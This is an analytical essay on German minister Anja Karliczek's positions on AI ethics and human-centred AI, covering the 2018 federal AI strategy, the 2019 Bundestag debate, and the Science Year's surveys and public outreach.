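# Anja Karliczek on AI ethics and human-centred AI

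## Who is Anja Karliczek, and what does the 2018 AI strategy say about ethics?

Anja Karliczek is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Angela Merkel's centre-right party. She headed the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) from 14 March 2018 to 8 December 2021, in Merkel's last cabinet. Born in 1971 in Ibbenbüren, in north-west Germany, she did an apprenticeship at Deutsche Bank in Osnabrück, joined her family's hotel business in 1993, and later took a degree in business administration while working there. She has sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2013. She specialised there in finance and occupational pensions before 2018, and took on artificial intelligence when she became minister.

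The government was already preparing a national AI strategy in Karliczek's first months as minister. Two ideas recur in the debate about it. Human-centred AI means AI whose purpose and design people judge by the benefit, dignity and freedom of those it affects. Trustworthy AI is the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. Karliczek and her colleagues invoked human-centred AI from the start, usually without defining it.

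### Three ministries and one text

The cabinet adopted a key points paper, the German Federal Government's *Eckpunkte der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), on 18 July 2018. The government then ran an online consultation, which drew 109 comments, and held six specialist forums, according to de.digital's *Federal Government adopts Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). Ministers approved the full text, the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), at a cabinet retreat in Potsdam on 15 November, and the Bundestag printed it as paper 19/5880.

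Karliczek's ministry prepared both documents jointly with the economics ministry, under her party colleague Peter Altmaier, and the labour ministry, under Hubertus Heil of the coalition partner, the Social Democrats (SPD). Altmaier forwarded the strategy to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. In his covering letter, printed in the German Federal Government's *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2018), he described it as a joint submission with the research and labour ministers. His officials seem to have written the draft. Fanta and Kurz (2018), in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, an article for the news site netzpolitik.org, reported that the economics ministry would turn the results of the consultation into a draft.

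The research ministry also had a strong claim to have shaped the strategy. In April 2018 it answered on behalf of the whole government when Green members of parliament asked about concrete aims for AI (German Federal Government, *Konkrete Ziele und Vorhaben der Bundesregierung im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2018). In the BMBF's *Aktionsplan Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), officials under a different minister described the ministry as one of the leads on the strategy and a decisive influence on it. But no chapter is attributed to a particular ministry. Karliczek put her name to the whole strategy, as did two colleagues with other priorities, one of them from another party. A sentence in it is therefore evidence of what she was prepared to support, but not necessarily of what she thought.

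### What she said herself

Karliczek gave her own view in two short statements, one for each adoption. de.digital, a government website on digital policy, published the July statement in English next to those of Altmaier and Heil. Karliczek said that AI was finding its way into everyday life and that "we want this technology to be used to help people". She said the government was therefore focusing its strategy on "its use for the people of our country". In the next sentence she called AI, if used in the right way, "a key enabler of growth and prosperity". The statement ends there, and she did not say what the right way would be or what sort of help people could expect.

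Altmaier hardly mentioned people. He was concerned with where the products would come from, and he said the main task was turning research findings into products and services. Heil also wanted Germany to lead the world and spoke of productivity, but he set conditions that someone could later check. He asked for as much investment in workers' skills as in technology. He wanted people and machines to cooperate, and AI at work to leave room for talent and self-determination while protecting health. Karliczek gave people the most prominent place of the three, though Heil was more specific about what AI should do for them.

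In a paper from the same month, Karliczek's parliamentary group, the CDU/CSU (2018), also wrote that it was important for technology to serve people (translated from the German). The sentence before that is about creating the right conditions fast enough to keep value creation in Germany, so the group expressed the same two ideas as Karliczek but mentioned the economy first.

Her November statement, which de.digital also published, begins with a slogan: "AI is made by people for people." She drew mostly research policy conclusions from it. Because people make AI, she argued, the country needs talented people, and therefore stronger AI teaching at universities and internationally known centres of excellence. She then turned to the public, saying that the transfer of AI to business and society "should not be a one-way street" and encouraging everyone to take part in the "ethical, legal and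 cultural shaping" of its use. She was the only one of the three ministers to use the word "ethical" in a statement that day. Altmaier spoke about three billion euros and keeping pace with the large platforms. Heil said that AI could benefit society only "if we place the focus on people", and he called involvement the basis for acceptance.

### Three goals of equal rank

Her phrase about shaping is close to the wording of the strategy, in which the government set three goals "of equal ranking". It wants to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, and so protect Germany's competitiveness. It wants responsible development and use of AI for the good of society. And it wants to integrate AI in society "in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms", through broad public dialogue and active policy.

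The strategy's three goals look less equal when their measures are compared. Its summary lists ten measures under competitiveness, seven under the good of society and four under integration. Most of the hard targets are in the first group: at least twelve centres and application hubs, 100 additional professorships, and 1,000 companies a year for AI trainers to contact. The common-good list has one such target, fifty flagship applications for the environment and the climate, and the integration list has none. The government planned to provide about three billion euros up to 2025 but gave no figure for any of the ethical measures.

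The German Federal Government addressed values in general terms. It said it would seek to ensure that AI did not undermine the fundamental values of the democratic order or constitutional rights, and it singled out freedom of action, privacy and control of one's own data. In the summer's key points paper, the government had based the responsible use of AI on European values "such as the inviolability of human dignity" (translated), along with privacy and equality. The matching goal in November refers instead to principles consistent with the "liberal democratic constitutional system". Since the German constitution opens with human dignity, this may be only a change of wording.

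The ministries use "human-centric" and "people-focused" repeatedly, mainly in passages about work, but never define them. They want employees to develop their skills, talents and creativity, and to have self-determination, security and health protection. They also want attention paid to the needs of employees with disabilities. Outside the workplace, the idea amounts to little more than orientation to the common good.

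The firmest legal promise also concerns work, which is Heil's field rather than Karliczek's. The government undertook to amend specific numbered sections of the Works Constitution Act, the law on works councils (elected employee bodies with a legal say in company decisions). The amendments would make clear that the councils' rights also apply when a firm brings in AI, including software that helps to select job applicants.

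### Ethics by design, transparency and traceable decisions

The strategy's best-known ethical formula is "ethics by, in and for design". Ethics by design usually means that engineers build ethical requirements into a system from the beginning instead of testing the finished product against them. The German Federal Government wanted the approach to cover every stage from research to deployment, monitoring and governance, and called it the hallmark of "AI made in Europe". It did not explain what each of the three prepositions adds, and it placed no obligation on developers. It came closest to a concrete measure in the chapter on technical standards, where it promised a standardisation roadmap with the German Institute for Standardization (DIN) and special attention to ethics in standards for autonomous machines and vehicles. In the same chapter, it left the development of standards primarily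 to the private sector.

The 2018 AI strategy covers transparency, meaning openness about where AI is used and how it reaches a result, in more detail. The ministries regarded transparency as the key to public trust, but acknowledged that many applications were still a "black box" and that the people affected often could not understand how a system had reached its decision. They wrote that for "trusted AI", it must be clear how the system makes decisions. This is a narrower notion than the EU's trustworthy AI, which also requires legality and robustness. The government promised to fund research into transparent and explainable systems, without naming a sum, and to adjust the law "wherever necessary".

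For people who want to challenge a particular decision, the strategy relies first on existing law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people a right to information about automated decisions that use their personal data, and a right to human review of fully automated decisions. The ministries wanted to go further, arguing that people must be able to examine the criteria, objectives and logic behind a decision in order to challenge discrimination. They also wanted transparency for systems that only prepare decisions. They raised the possibility of having public agencies or private auditors check algorithms, and of requiring companies to show these bodies every element of the process without giving up commercial secrets.

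These are all promises to review. The government "examines the possibility" of auditing bodies, and it "will assess how" AI systems can become transparent, predictable and verifiable. The corresponding item in the July key points paper was to ensure (*Sicherstellung*) transparency, traceability and verifiability. The strategy's explanatory text still contains the stronger demand as a general rule, but the measure above it is now only an assessment. The consultation suggests that the wording changed because both sides of a dispute could accept a review. The ministries reported that some people feared stricter regulation would hamper investment, while others wanted rules against opaque decisions.

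Fanta and Kurz had already called the key points paper's hope for transparent procedures a pious wish (translated). They asked why companies with AI business models would want to let users look inside. The research funding addresses the technical part of that complaint, but the commercial part needs a legal duty to disclose, which the government had so far only considered.

### Data protection and public dialogue

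The German Federal Government wanted to considerably increase the amount of high-quality data available for research and business without violating anyone's right to control their own data. These aims are in tension. The government promised to fund research on anonymising and pseudonymising data and on synthetic training data, which developers generate to reduce their need for real records. It would also invite data protection authorities and business associations to a round table to write joint guidelines. This was a concrete step, though such guidelines are not binding. On the legal side, the government would check existing rules for loopholes, explore a separate law on employees' data, and examine whether the current framework allowed personal data to serve economic development. Because it included this last question, the review could lead to looser rules as easily as tighter ones.

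The strategy has an ambivalent chapter on public dialogue. The ministries wrote that if Germany is to lead the world, AI "needs to be viewed, desired and shaped as an opportunity". They worried that a lack of knowledge and acceptance would slow the technology down and put off investors. Civil society groups had told them in the consultation that they wanted a part in shaping the technology, not public relations to foster acceptance. The chapter's measures go some way towards both promoting acceptance and involving the public.

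The government promised a Digital Work and Society Future Fund to support citizens' labs, education projects and dialogue between science, business and civil society. It would also expand the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), an expert forum that the research ministry had initiated in 2017, according to a parliamentary question to the German Federal Government. These measures are funded, but the chapter ends with a communications strategy that aims, among other things, to improve Germany's image in AI around the world. Karliczek's phrase "not a one-way street" fits the citizens' labs better than the image campaign, and her ministry's own contribution, the Science Year 2019, would have to balance the two.

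### The Data Ethics Commission

The government was waiting for a Data Ethics Commission to supply much of the detail. The CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU and the SPD had agreed in their coalition treaty of early 2018 to set up the commission, which would propose a framework for data policy, algorithms and AI within a year. The interior and justice ministries gave it the government's guiding questions in June, according to *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* from FIfF, the German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. Although the commission had the main ethical brief, neither of those ministries was Karliczek's or one of the three that prepared the strategy.

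The strategy went to the cabinet only weeks after the commission had begun work. That summer, Fanta and Kurz had thought it impossible for the commission, whose proposals were due by mid-2019, to produce substantial results in time for the government's digital plans. They were right about the timing but slightly underestimated the commission's input. In a long passage that draws on the commission's early recommendations, the German Federal Government called for skills in critical reflection and warned that scientists and civil society must not become ever more dependent on money from the leading AI companies. It also adopted the commission's view that users of data and algorithms should document that use transparently. It promised to "take into account" whatever else the commission recommended, which left it free to reject those recommendations.

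### Two charges from the summer of 2018

The criticism in the article is Fanta and Kurz's own, though it can be mistaken for FIfF's because the association reprinted the article in its journal. The reprint brought it to a wider professional audience. Two of their several complaints about the key points paper can be compared with the final text.

One was that the paper had, embarrassingly, no definition of AI. They expected research fields of every kind to adopt the label in the hope of money. The complaint was accurate, and by November the ministries had dealt with it. They conceded that no definition was generally valid, and then distinguished "strong" AI, with intellectual capabilities equal to or beyond those of humans, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The strategy concerns the weak kind. It covers five areas:

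- automated deduction and machine-based proofs
- knowledge-based systems, which simulate human expertise
- pattern analysis and recognition, machine learning in particular
- robotics
- interaction between people and machines through language, images and gestures

That leaves out very little of the field as it was in 2018. The ministries also said that their research funding would not focus on individual approaches. A researcher seeking a grant could still easily find a place on the list, so the definition did not resolve the worry behind the complaint.

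Fanta and Kurz also criticised Karliczek by name. They wrote that the government saw AI as an area in which science had to work for business, and that this matched the minister's own outlook. In their view, she confused education with vocational training and saw universities as mere suppliers to the economy. They did not quote her, but referred readers to a newspaper report about her and the universities. Their judgement of her is thinly supported, but their account of the government's view fairly describes the tone of the key points paper, in which the ministries wrote that know-how from German research had to be turned into value creation to a greater degree.

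The final strategy keeps that tone in places, but "supplier" describes its emphasis better than its whole content. Some of the new centres were to have knowledge transfer and close cooperation with industry as their core business, and the ministries praised the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for more than 70 spin-off companies. They also promised money for basic research, the 100 professorships and the work on explainability, none of which had to be commissioned by a company. In *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), published by the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft (Helmholtz Association), a large group of public research centres, its president Otmar Wiestler called the strategy a very important step, though he also had funding to hope for.

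Fanta and Kurz also complained in the same article that the key points paper did not mention how society would share the gains from automation. In November the ministries offered a great deal on retraining and works councils, but still had no proposal for sharing those gains.

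## How did she set a European path apart from the United States and China?

Karliczek presented the AI strategy to the Bundestag on 15 February 2019, three months after the cabinet adopted it. The government printed her speech in its bulletin as *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung, Anja Karliczek* (2019). She began by saying she expected AI to bring faster and more precise treatment for diseases such as cancer, safer traffic, and help with Germany's energy transition. Then she divided the strategy into four pillars.

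### Business, talent, networks and values

She first said that the government would help companies, above all the small and medium-sized firms of the *Mittelstand*, to use AI by bringing research and practice closer together. "Only then", she said (translated, as are the later quotations from German), could Germany keep up in the competition between the United States and China. The goal was to make Germany the world's leading location for AI, and she repeated the promise of three billion euros. Second, she described the competition as mainly one for skilled people, and promised the 100 professorships and a programme for young researchers.

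Under her third heading, networks, she listed new centres in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen, which the government would link with the DFKI and other sites. She said Germany had agreed with Japan to do more joint research on autonomous driving and would work "above all" with France.

While discussing partners, Karliczek argued that the coming technology was so important that Europe at least, "if not the entire democratic world", had to work together to make its values guardrails for progress. She named individual freedom, tolerance and democratic coexistence. She said these principles would make "AI made in Germany" shine, and they formed the fourth pillar.

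"We are not in China," Karliczek said, adding that Germans would never accept total control by the state. They were not in the United States either, she said, and Germany was taking its own path, guided by "our Christian view of the human being". This view, the CDU's traditional ethical foundation, gives every person an inviolable dignity. She said that all technological progress had to be subordinate to it and that AI had to serve people. She also cited the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which was about to turn 70, and called human dignity, personal rights and individual freedom the foundations of life together.

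### The missing objection to the United States

Karliczek told the Bundestag what she rejected in China but not what she rejected in the United States. The values she listed are a good argument against state surveillance, but they do not explain why Germany should do anything differently from a fellow democracy. The American constitution also protects individual freedom, and Christianity is at least as visible in American politics as in German politics.

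Others in the coalition had explained the difference two months earlier, when the research committee discussed the opposition motions, as recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019). The parliamentary state secretary, answering for the government, put the military share of American AI funding at 75 per cent. He said the German government wanted technology for civil society and refused to mix civil and military programmes. The SPD members objected instead to the steering of shoppers' behaviour and a purely economic outlook.

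Karliczek may have left such points out for diplomatic reasons. A minister who hopes the whole democratic world will agree on guardrails needs the United States to take part, which gives her some reason to be polite. A month later, Xu (2019) argued in *Meet China's AI Competition*, published by an American institute for German studies, that Germany needed a partnership with the United States. But the diplomatic reading makes "our own path" harder to understand. If Germany and the United States share the values, the difference must lie in how they apply them, and she gave no example.

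Karliczek named no ban, disclosure duty or supervisory body to show how Europe differs, although a law would have been the obvious example. She also did not mention the GDPR, the best-known legal difference between Europe and the United States. The fundamental rights in Germany's Basic Law bind the state directly, so the constitution already rules out total state control. Complaints against private companies depend mostly on ordinary legislation, so a country needs statutes if it wants to treat its technology companies differently from how the United States does.

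She based the German path partly on the Christian view of the human being and partly on the constitution, the Basic Law. Both put human dignity first, but the Basic Law is the only one that citizens, religious or not, can invoke in court. The Christian view was also her party's language, and she was presenting a text that she shared with a Social Democratic minister.

In its strategy, the government had given competitiveness and the common good equal rank. Karliczek went further, at least in principle, by putting a view of the human being above technology and demanding that progress conform to it. She did not say who would decide when that view and technological progress conflicted.

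She also did not explain how Europe could follow a separate path while competing in a race. In the same speech she wanted to keep up with both rivals and to lead the world. Chancellor Merkel had linked these aims in an interview two days before the cabinet adopted the strategy. According to *AI*, a page on the German Federal Government's website, she argued that Germany and Europe had to lead in AI and that this would determine "whether and how we can defend our European values". The argument is that a country that buys its AI abroad also imports other people's rules. It is plausible, but it makes values depend on success in the market, where Germany was well behind. Xu put Germany's share of the world's AI companies at 3 per cent, against 40 per cent for the United States and 11 per cent for China.

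### "AI made in Germany" as a label

The label "AI made in Germany", which Karliczek wanted to promote in her speech, had already appeared in the German Federal Government's *Key points AI Strategy* (2018), the English version of the July paper. The cabinet wanted it to become a globally recognised quality mark. The paper included that goal in its paragraph on excellence and the transfer of research into products, and covered European values in the next paragraph. Karliczek connected the two by presenting those values as what made the product special.

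Helge Braun, the head of Merkel's chancellery, put this more clearly at a research conference in March 2019. He said Germany had to find its "own way" with algorithms and data, and that the label should in future stand for very good AI solutions that also respected European values and the German understanding of the rule of law. *Forschungsgipfel 2019* (2019), a press release from the Stifterverband, one of the organisers, reported that he thought this could become a trademark of Germany and Europe. Neither Braun nor Karliczek proposed published criteria for the label or anyone to check them, so at this stage it was closer to advertising than to certification.

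### How the other parties answered

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/81* (2019), the stenographic record, shows that no later speaker took up the Christian view of the human being. Manja Schüle of the SPD, part of Karliczek's own coalition, did return to the contrast with the two powers and drew it more fully. She said that Germany would neither monitor people's behaviour, as in China, nor exploit it purely for profit, as in the United States. People would be at the centre "not as an object, but as a responsible citizen". Schüle thus criticised the United States as well as China and gave human-centred AI a secular basis.

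Petra Sitte of the Left Party had no objection to the statement that AI must serve people, with which, she noted, the strategy begins. But she said she could not find the idea in the details, where the government thought only about competition and Germany as a business location. She said that anyone who spoke of "AI made in Germany" had not understood what was going on. National strategies were all rather alike, she argued, and she asked why countries did not share out the work. *Global AI race* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2018), which compares the French, American and Chinese strategies, gives her some support. It identifies distinct approaches, but finds that all three governments counted on AI to drive progress and solve problems in almost any field.

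Two speakers with very different politics complained that the focus on ethics produced no results. Daniela Kluckert of the liberal FDP said that Karliczek and her coalition colleagues talked mainly about ethical questions, and that someone also had to answer them. She wanted a list of every German rule that held AI back. Jessica Tatti of the Left Party mocked the planned AI observatory, saying its observations might one day lead the government to consider voluntary audits. René Röspel of the SPD interjected that this was technology assessment and entirely the right approach. Tatti had a point about the audits, since the strategy only promised to examine them.

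The right-wing AfD doubted that anyone would follow a European example. Joana Cotar thought it was wrong to expect other countries to copy German and European data protection, which she considered an obstacle to AI. Her colleague Marc Jongen asked whether the coalition really expected China to adopt its standards on diversity and gender equality. His question does not quite address Karliczek's argument, because she had hoped for common guardrails among democracies and had said nothing about persuading China. But if competitors outside those guardrails can move faster, that is a problem for her economic goals.

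Röspel asked whether Germany had to aim for world market leadership at all. He pointed out that there were 1.4 billion Chinese and 80 million Germans, and he did not believe that Germany could catch up by spending more. He seemed ready to accept that Germany might not become the market leader if it first asked how AI could help people live better. Shortly before, his party colleague Falko Mohrs had told the house that the coalition wanted Germany and Europe to lead the world market. Of all the speakers, Röspel came closest to choosing between the two aims that Karliczek had put side by side.

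Members disagreed on how far ahead China was. Cotar said that China would invest the equivalent of 150 billion dollars by 2030, and Kluckert spoke of thirty times the German sum. In committee in December, the government had put China's investment at five billion euros by 2030. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP asked how anyone would know that the strategy had succeeded, and whether it would be when the Chinese rang up to say they were giving in. Michael Meister, a parliamentary state secretary in the research ministry, had told the FDP that performance indicators were not appropriate for a strategy of this kind.

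The sharpest exchange was about whether the path was European or merely German. Anna Christmann of the Greens called it a mistake to promote "AI made in Germany" instead of "AI made in Europe". She said the government was neglecting ELLIS and CLAIRE, two European research networks, and that leaving AI to autocracies like China would lead to social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens' behaviour. Andreas Steier of the CDU/CSU interjected that the strategy included the European label. Nadine Schön, also of the CDU/CSU, replied that the DFKI was just taking the lead in CLAIRE. Ronja Kemmer, the group's last speaker, said that the German and European labels belonged together, and Karliczek did not speak again.

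Steier was right about the text, and the government had also sought European cooperation. In December Altmaier had called for it as a way to close the gap with China and the United States, according to Reuters' *Germany seeks European cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2018). But the CDU/CSU had said openly in the committee that it preferred to build a national network before approaching its European neighbours, which was more or less Christmann's complaint. An article in Blätter, a German political monthly, went further and accused the government of deliberately acting without its European partners. The European Commission wanted 20 billion euros for AI by 2020, half of it from national budgets, and the German government was hesitating. One reason, according to the article, was Germany's innovation partnership with China, its most important trading partner. Karliczek had rejected Chinese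 state control but said nothing about this partnership.

### The Greens' motion of November 2018

The Greens had described a European path in some detail before the strategy existed. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a motion dated 6 November, Christmann, Janecek and colleagues (2018) argued that Germany should avoid a "blind race" with the United States or China and develop an independent European way. They warned that AI could bring far-reaching surveillance and limits on civil liberties in authoritarian states such as China. In the United States, it could give even more power to digital companies that already dominated their markets, at the expense of data protection, consumers and fair competition.

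They shared Merkel's view that a country needs technological strength to set its own rules. They differed from Karliczek's speech most clearly on law. A consistent legal framework was "a precondition and not a brake" for the use of AI, they wrote, and they listed what should be in it:

- legal duties to make decisions about citizens traceable and to disclose the data behind them, especially in public services, education, health and credit
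- lighter treatment for less sensitive uses, where checks on suspicion could be enough
- a way for people to challenge automated decisions in court, and wider rights for consumer associations to sue
- transparency rules for AI that selects or writes news on influential platforms

The first two items amount to a simple system of regulation by risk. The Greens also wanted a global AI summit modelled on the climate conferences and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The government had planned 500,000 euros for a Franco-German research network. The Greens considered this far too little and asked for 100 million euros in 2019 for research institutes linked across Europe. The government's small sum is hard to reconcile with Karliczek's emphasis on working with France "above all".

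The Bundestag rejected the motion at the end of the February debate. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against it, the Greens and the Left Party voted for it, and the FDP abstained. Governing parties in Germany almost always vote down opposition motions, so the committee's discussion is more informative than the result. The SPD members praised the motion's focus on European values but thought the strategy had superseded it. The CDU/CSU members warned against early over-regulation that would restrict scientific freedom, and preferred to wait for the Bundestag's own commission of inquiry on AI. Karliczek's silence about law therefore matched what her parliamentary group wanted at the time.

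### The same language in Brussels

The European Commission had already used similar terms in April 2018, when its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* presented AI as a tool to serve people. A year later, two months after Karliczek's speech, the Commission published a strategy for "human-centric" AI. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, reported that the Commission expected ethics to create trust, and trust to give European companies a competitive advantage and a distinctive brand. This is much the same idea as Karliczek's shining label. The Commission, however, also had seven requirements from an expert group, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, which it planned to test in practice.

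A later academic study, *Artificial intelligence and European identity*, covers nine Commission strategy papers, 71 speeches and 67 press releases from April 2018 to May 2021. It mainly criticises the Commission for making "human-centric" and "trustworthy" sound European by repeating them, without tying them firmly to particular European values. The Commission often explained "human-centric" in terms of human well-being, but a despotic government can also provide prosperity and good health care. According to the study, the Commission also treated the two rivals unevenly. It invited the United States to make AI more "people-friendly", on the grounds that the values were Western, but seemed to rule out cooperation with China. It looked for allies such as Japan, Canada and Australia, and never specified what was uniquely European about its approach.

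Much of this also applies to Karliczek, who treated the two countries just as unevenly and also looked to Japan. The objection about well-being applies less to her, because she tied serving people to dignity, personal rights and freedom. A despot who provides good hospitals would not meet that standard. Like the Commission, she had difficulty saying what separated Europe from other democracies.

At the end of 2019, Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle, interviewed Ina Schieferdecker, a computer scientist and senior official in Karliczek's ministry, for *What is a European artificial intelligence?* (Abbany, 2019). The published answers are weak evidence of Karliczek's own thinking, and of what Schieferdecker said in the interview. Deutsche Welle warned readers that the ministry had redacted and altered the text before approving it, and that it did not entirely match the recording.

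## How was AI to serve people and earn their trust?

At the end of her February speech to the Bundestag, Karliczek said that AI was coming and that the government would go "into society" to discuss its opportunities and risks, starting in March with the Science Year on AI. She described the government's strategy as a learning system, like AI itself.

Taken together, Karliczek's statements over the rest of 2019 suggest a simple view of trust, that people would accept AI once they understood it, had discussed it and could see how it benefited them. She never set this view out at length. The statements were short, and most appeared in press releases, which press officers usually help to word.

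### The Science Year opens

The research ministry was running its 19th Science Year with Wissenschaft im Dialog, an organisation that the big German research bodies founded to bring science to the public. Karliczek opened the AI year on 19 March under the slogan "AI: we decide how!" (translated). "AI should be made by people for people", she said in the opening press release, Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *KI* (2019), adding that this mattered to her. In November 2018 she had said that AI *is* made by people for people. The new wording turns a slogan into a demand, though she did not say who should meet it. On risks, she said only that science and research would help to cushion them.

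She invited citizens to learn about AI and discover what it could do in their daily lives. She also wanted to encourage them to discuss how to shape the society of the future with it. Discussion was part of the plan from the start, but it came after learning and discovering, which both presuppose that AI has something to offer. The ministry funded 19 projects for the year. Markus Weißkopf, managing director of Wissenschaft im Dialog, saw a great need for exchange among specialists and in the general population.

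The most visible project was the MS Wissenschaft, a 100-metre cargo vessel that used to carry coal. It opened an exhibition on AI in Berlin on 16 May, at the start of a tour of 27 German cities and four Austrian ones. Entry was free, and visitors could help train an AI system, try a simulated ride in a self-driving car, or take a quiz. According to *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz die Zukunft gestalten* (2019), a joint press release by the BMBF and Wissenschaft im Dialog, Karliczek called AI the driver of the economy and of progress at the opening, and said that "we always want to put the benefit for people at the centre". She said scientists from various disciplines were helping to make sure of this.

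The exhibits came straight from research institutes, which is a good way to show people how AI works, but it meant that the people explaining AI were mostly the people building it. The organisers did ask visitors what limits AI systems should have, and they held discussions on deck at many of the stops. But neither they nor Karliczek, in announcing the opening and the tour, described how the answers would reach the officials working on the strategy. If the strategy was to reflect lessons from the public, as she had told the Bundestag, those officials needed a way to receive the answers.

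### Medicine and the first survey

In July Karliczek began hosting discussions herself, in a series called "Karliczek. Impulse. Wie wir Künstliche Intelligenz nutzen wollen" ("how we want to use artificial intelligence"), a title that presupposes people will use AI. Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *Pressevorschau Juli 2019* (2019) announced the topic of the first evening, on 10 July at the ministry's Berlin office, as "AI as assistant doctor: can AI save lives?"

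Three researchers joined her, according to Fraunhofer MEVIS's *Horst Hahn at AI Expert Discussion at the BMBF*: Horst Hahn, who directs that institute for digital medicine; Manja Marz, a bioinformatician from Jena; and Philipp Kellmeyer, from the university hospital in Freiburg. Hahn gave the opening lecture and talked about PANTHER, a project to use AI to help doctors choose chemotherapy, which his institute coordinated and the research ministry funded. Kellmeyer, a neurologist who works on the ethics of his field, said before the event that AI in medicine would raise fundamental questions about the relationship between medical staff and patients.

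The Science Year had commissioned a survey for the occasion from the polling company Civey. The results are in Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin?* (2019), a press release that describes the survey as representative but gives no sample size:

- 67 per cent were in favour of using AI in medicine, for example in diagnosis.
- About 23 per cent would trust a doctor's diagnosis "clearly more" or "rather more" if the doctor had support from AI.
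- 35 per cent said that it would make no difference to their trust.
- 57 per cent supported, in principle, the provision of anonymised health data if this improved AI diagnoses. Over 30 per cent were not willing.

The organisers added the second and third figures together and correctly announced that more than half of citizens would trust an AI-supported diagnosis about as much as a purely medical one, or more. The other 42 per cent or so either would trust it less or had no opinion, and the organisers did not break that group down. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9 per cent of respondents favoured AI in medicine without saying they would trust the resulting diagnosis as much as a purely medical one.

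A poll by Bitkom, the digital industry's association, suggests the same. *Künstliche Intelligenz kann Ärzte effektiv unterstützen* (2019) reports that 31 per cent of the 1,005 people surveyed, all aged 16 and over, said they would regularly get a second opinion from an AI in future. Bitkom presented this as good news, and perhaps it is, but giving a second opinion is a modest role for AI.

### Did the numbers call for education or for safeguards?

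Karliczek concluded from the Civey survey that citizens saw the opportunities of AI in medicine, which encouraged the ministry to keep funding it. But she also concluded that AI-supported diagnoses required trust in the technology. "We must strengthen that", she said, and she called information about intelligent medical systems and public discussion of them important steps.

She mentioned only these steps, though she did not claim they were the only ones. Little in the survey favours them over others, because Civey's published figures don't include people's reasons for their answers. Some people who would trust an AI-supported diagnosis less may misunderstand what the software does, and an exhibition or a good talk could help them. Others may understand it perfectly well and want to know who tested it, on which patients, and who is answerable when it fails. More information about how AI works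 would do little for them without good answers to those questions.

The figures on health data are the hardest to explain by ignorance alone. People who refuse to share anonymised records may not know what anonymisation is, or they may know that it can fail, since such records can sometimes be linked back to individuals. *Digitale Zukunft*, the digital strategy of the research ministry (BMBF), called data protection and data security "the basis for trust in the new possibilities" of digital health. On that view, safeguards come first and persuasion builds on them. The survey results are compatible with both remedies, but those on data support safeguards somewhat more.

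A later review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that people in Germany had the same mixture of particularly high trust in health applications and widespread worries about data protection. It recommended involving interested groups more closely in making AI policy, which goes further than explaining the policy to them.

The second evening of the series, on 17 October, was about farming. Civey had surveyed 2,500 adults on 14 and 15 October. Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *Nachhaltigkeitsgarant KI?* (2019) reported that 67 per cent saw AI in agriculture as a guarantee of more sustainability, and that 86 per cent favoured using it to save chemical pesticides. The higher figure fits Karliczek's idea that people accept AI when they see the benefit, but a question that mentions fewer pesticides also partly measures what people think of pesticides. Respondents also doubted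 that the benefit had arrived, as 60 per cent believed that AI still played a minor part in most farmers' daily work. The organisers agreed that widespread use would need more research and development.

### A board game for schools

The evidence supported Karliczek more strongly on schools. The pollster forsa questioned 750 young people aged 14 to 18 for the ministry, and Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *Mehrheit der deutschen Jugendlichen weiß nicht, was Maschinelles Lernen ist* (2019) reported the results on 11 October. It found that 72 per cent felt badly informed about AI at school and 54 per cent said they could not explain the principle of machine learning. These figures are self-assessments, not test results. Still, 86 per cent wanted lessons to cover AI more fully, which seems a clear argument for education.

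The ministry's answer was a board game for people aged 12 and over, "Mensch, Maschine!" ("Human, Machine!"), which it had initiated with the Deutsche Telekom Stiftung, a foundation, and which the University of Paderborn developed. Simone Opel, one of the developers, explained the rules in a ready-made package of interviews for radio stations:

1. One player takes the part of the human and moves the pieces after thinking about it.
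2. The others act as parts of the machine. They have a fixed set of possible moves for each situation and pick one at random.
3. Whenever the machine loses, the players remove the last move that it made.
4. Over many rounds the bad moves disappear, until the machine wins every game.

Opel compared this to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through the consequences of its own actions. The game shows this well because players can watch a "machine" that understands nothing become unbeatable. By 12 November more than 2,000 schools, youth groups, clubs and institutions had ordered the game and its teaching materials, according to Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *Spielerisch KI begreifen* (2019), an invitation to watch Karliczek discuss it with pupils in Berlin.

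In the same radio package, Karliczek gave her longest explanation of why understanding AI matters. She said that AI offered many opportunities, but that reservations, false ideas and worries dominated in society. She wanted people to deal with AI rationally and responsibly, so she said it belonged in education, "the earlier, the better". Her claim that these attitudes dominated is hard to reconcile with the July survey, in which two thirds were in favour of AI in medicine. Perhaps people are uneasy about AI in general but like particular uses of it. Even then, she treated worries and false ideas as one problem, although a worry can be well founded.

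She wanted pupils to be enthusiastic about AI but also to think about limits on its use. The important question to discuss with them, she said, was how far "we want to and may go", because society did not want to put everything into practice just because it was technically possible. This is one of the few places where she suggested that some AI applications might be rejected. She wanted to raise the question with young people because they were the future programmers and developers. Most of them will instead be patients, job applicants and borrowers, for whom the ethical questions are rather different.

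The teaching materials were broader than her remark. Opel said teachers could use them in ethics, philosophy and history as well as computer science, and that pupils might do role plays or give a chatbot a Turing test, judging whether its answers could pass for a person's.

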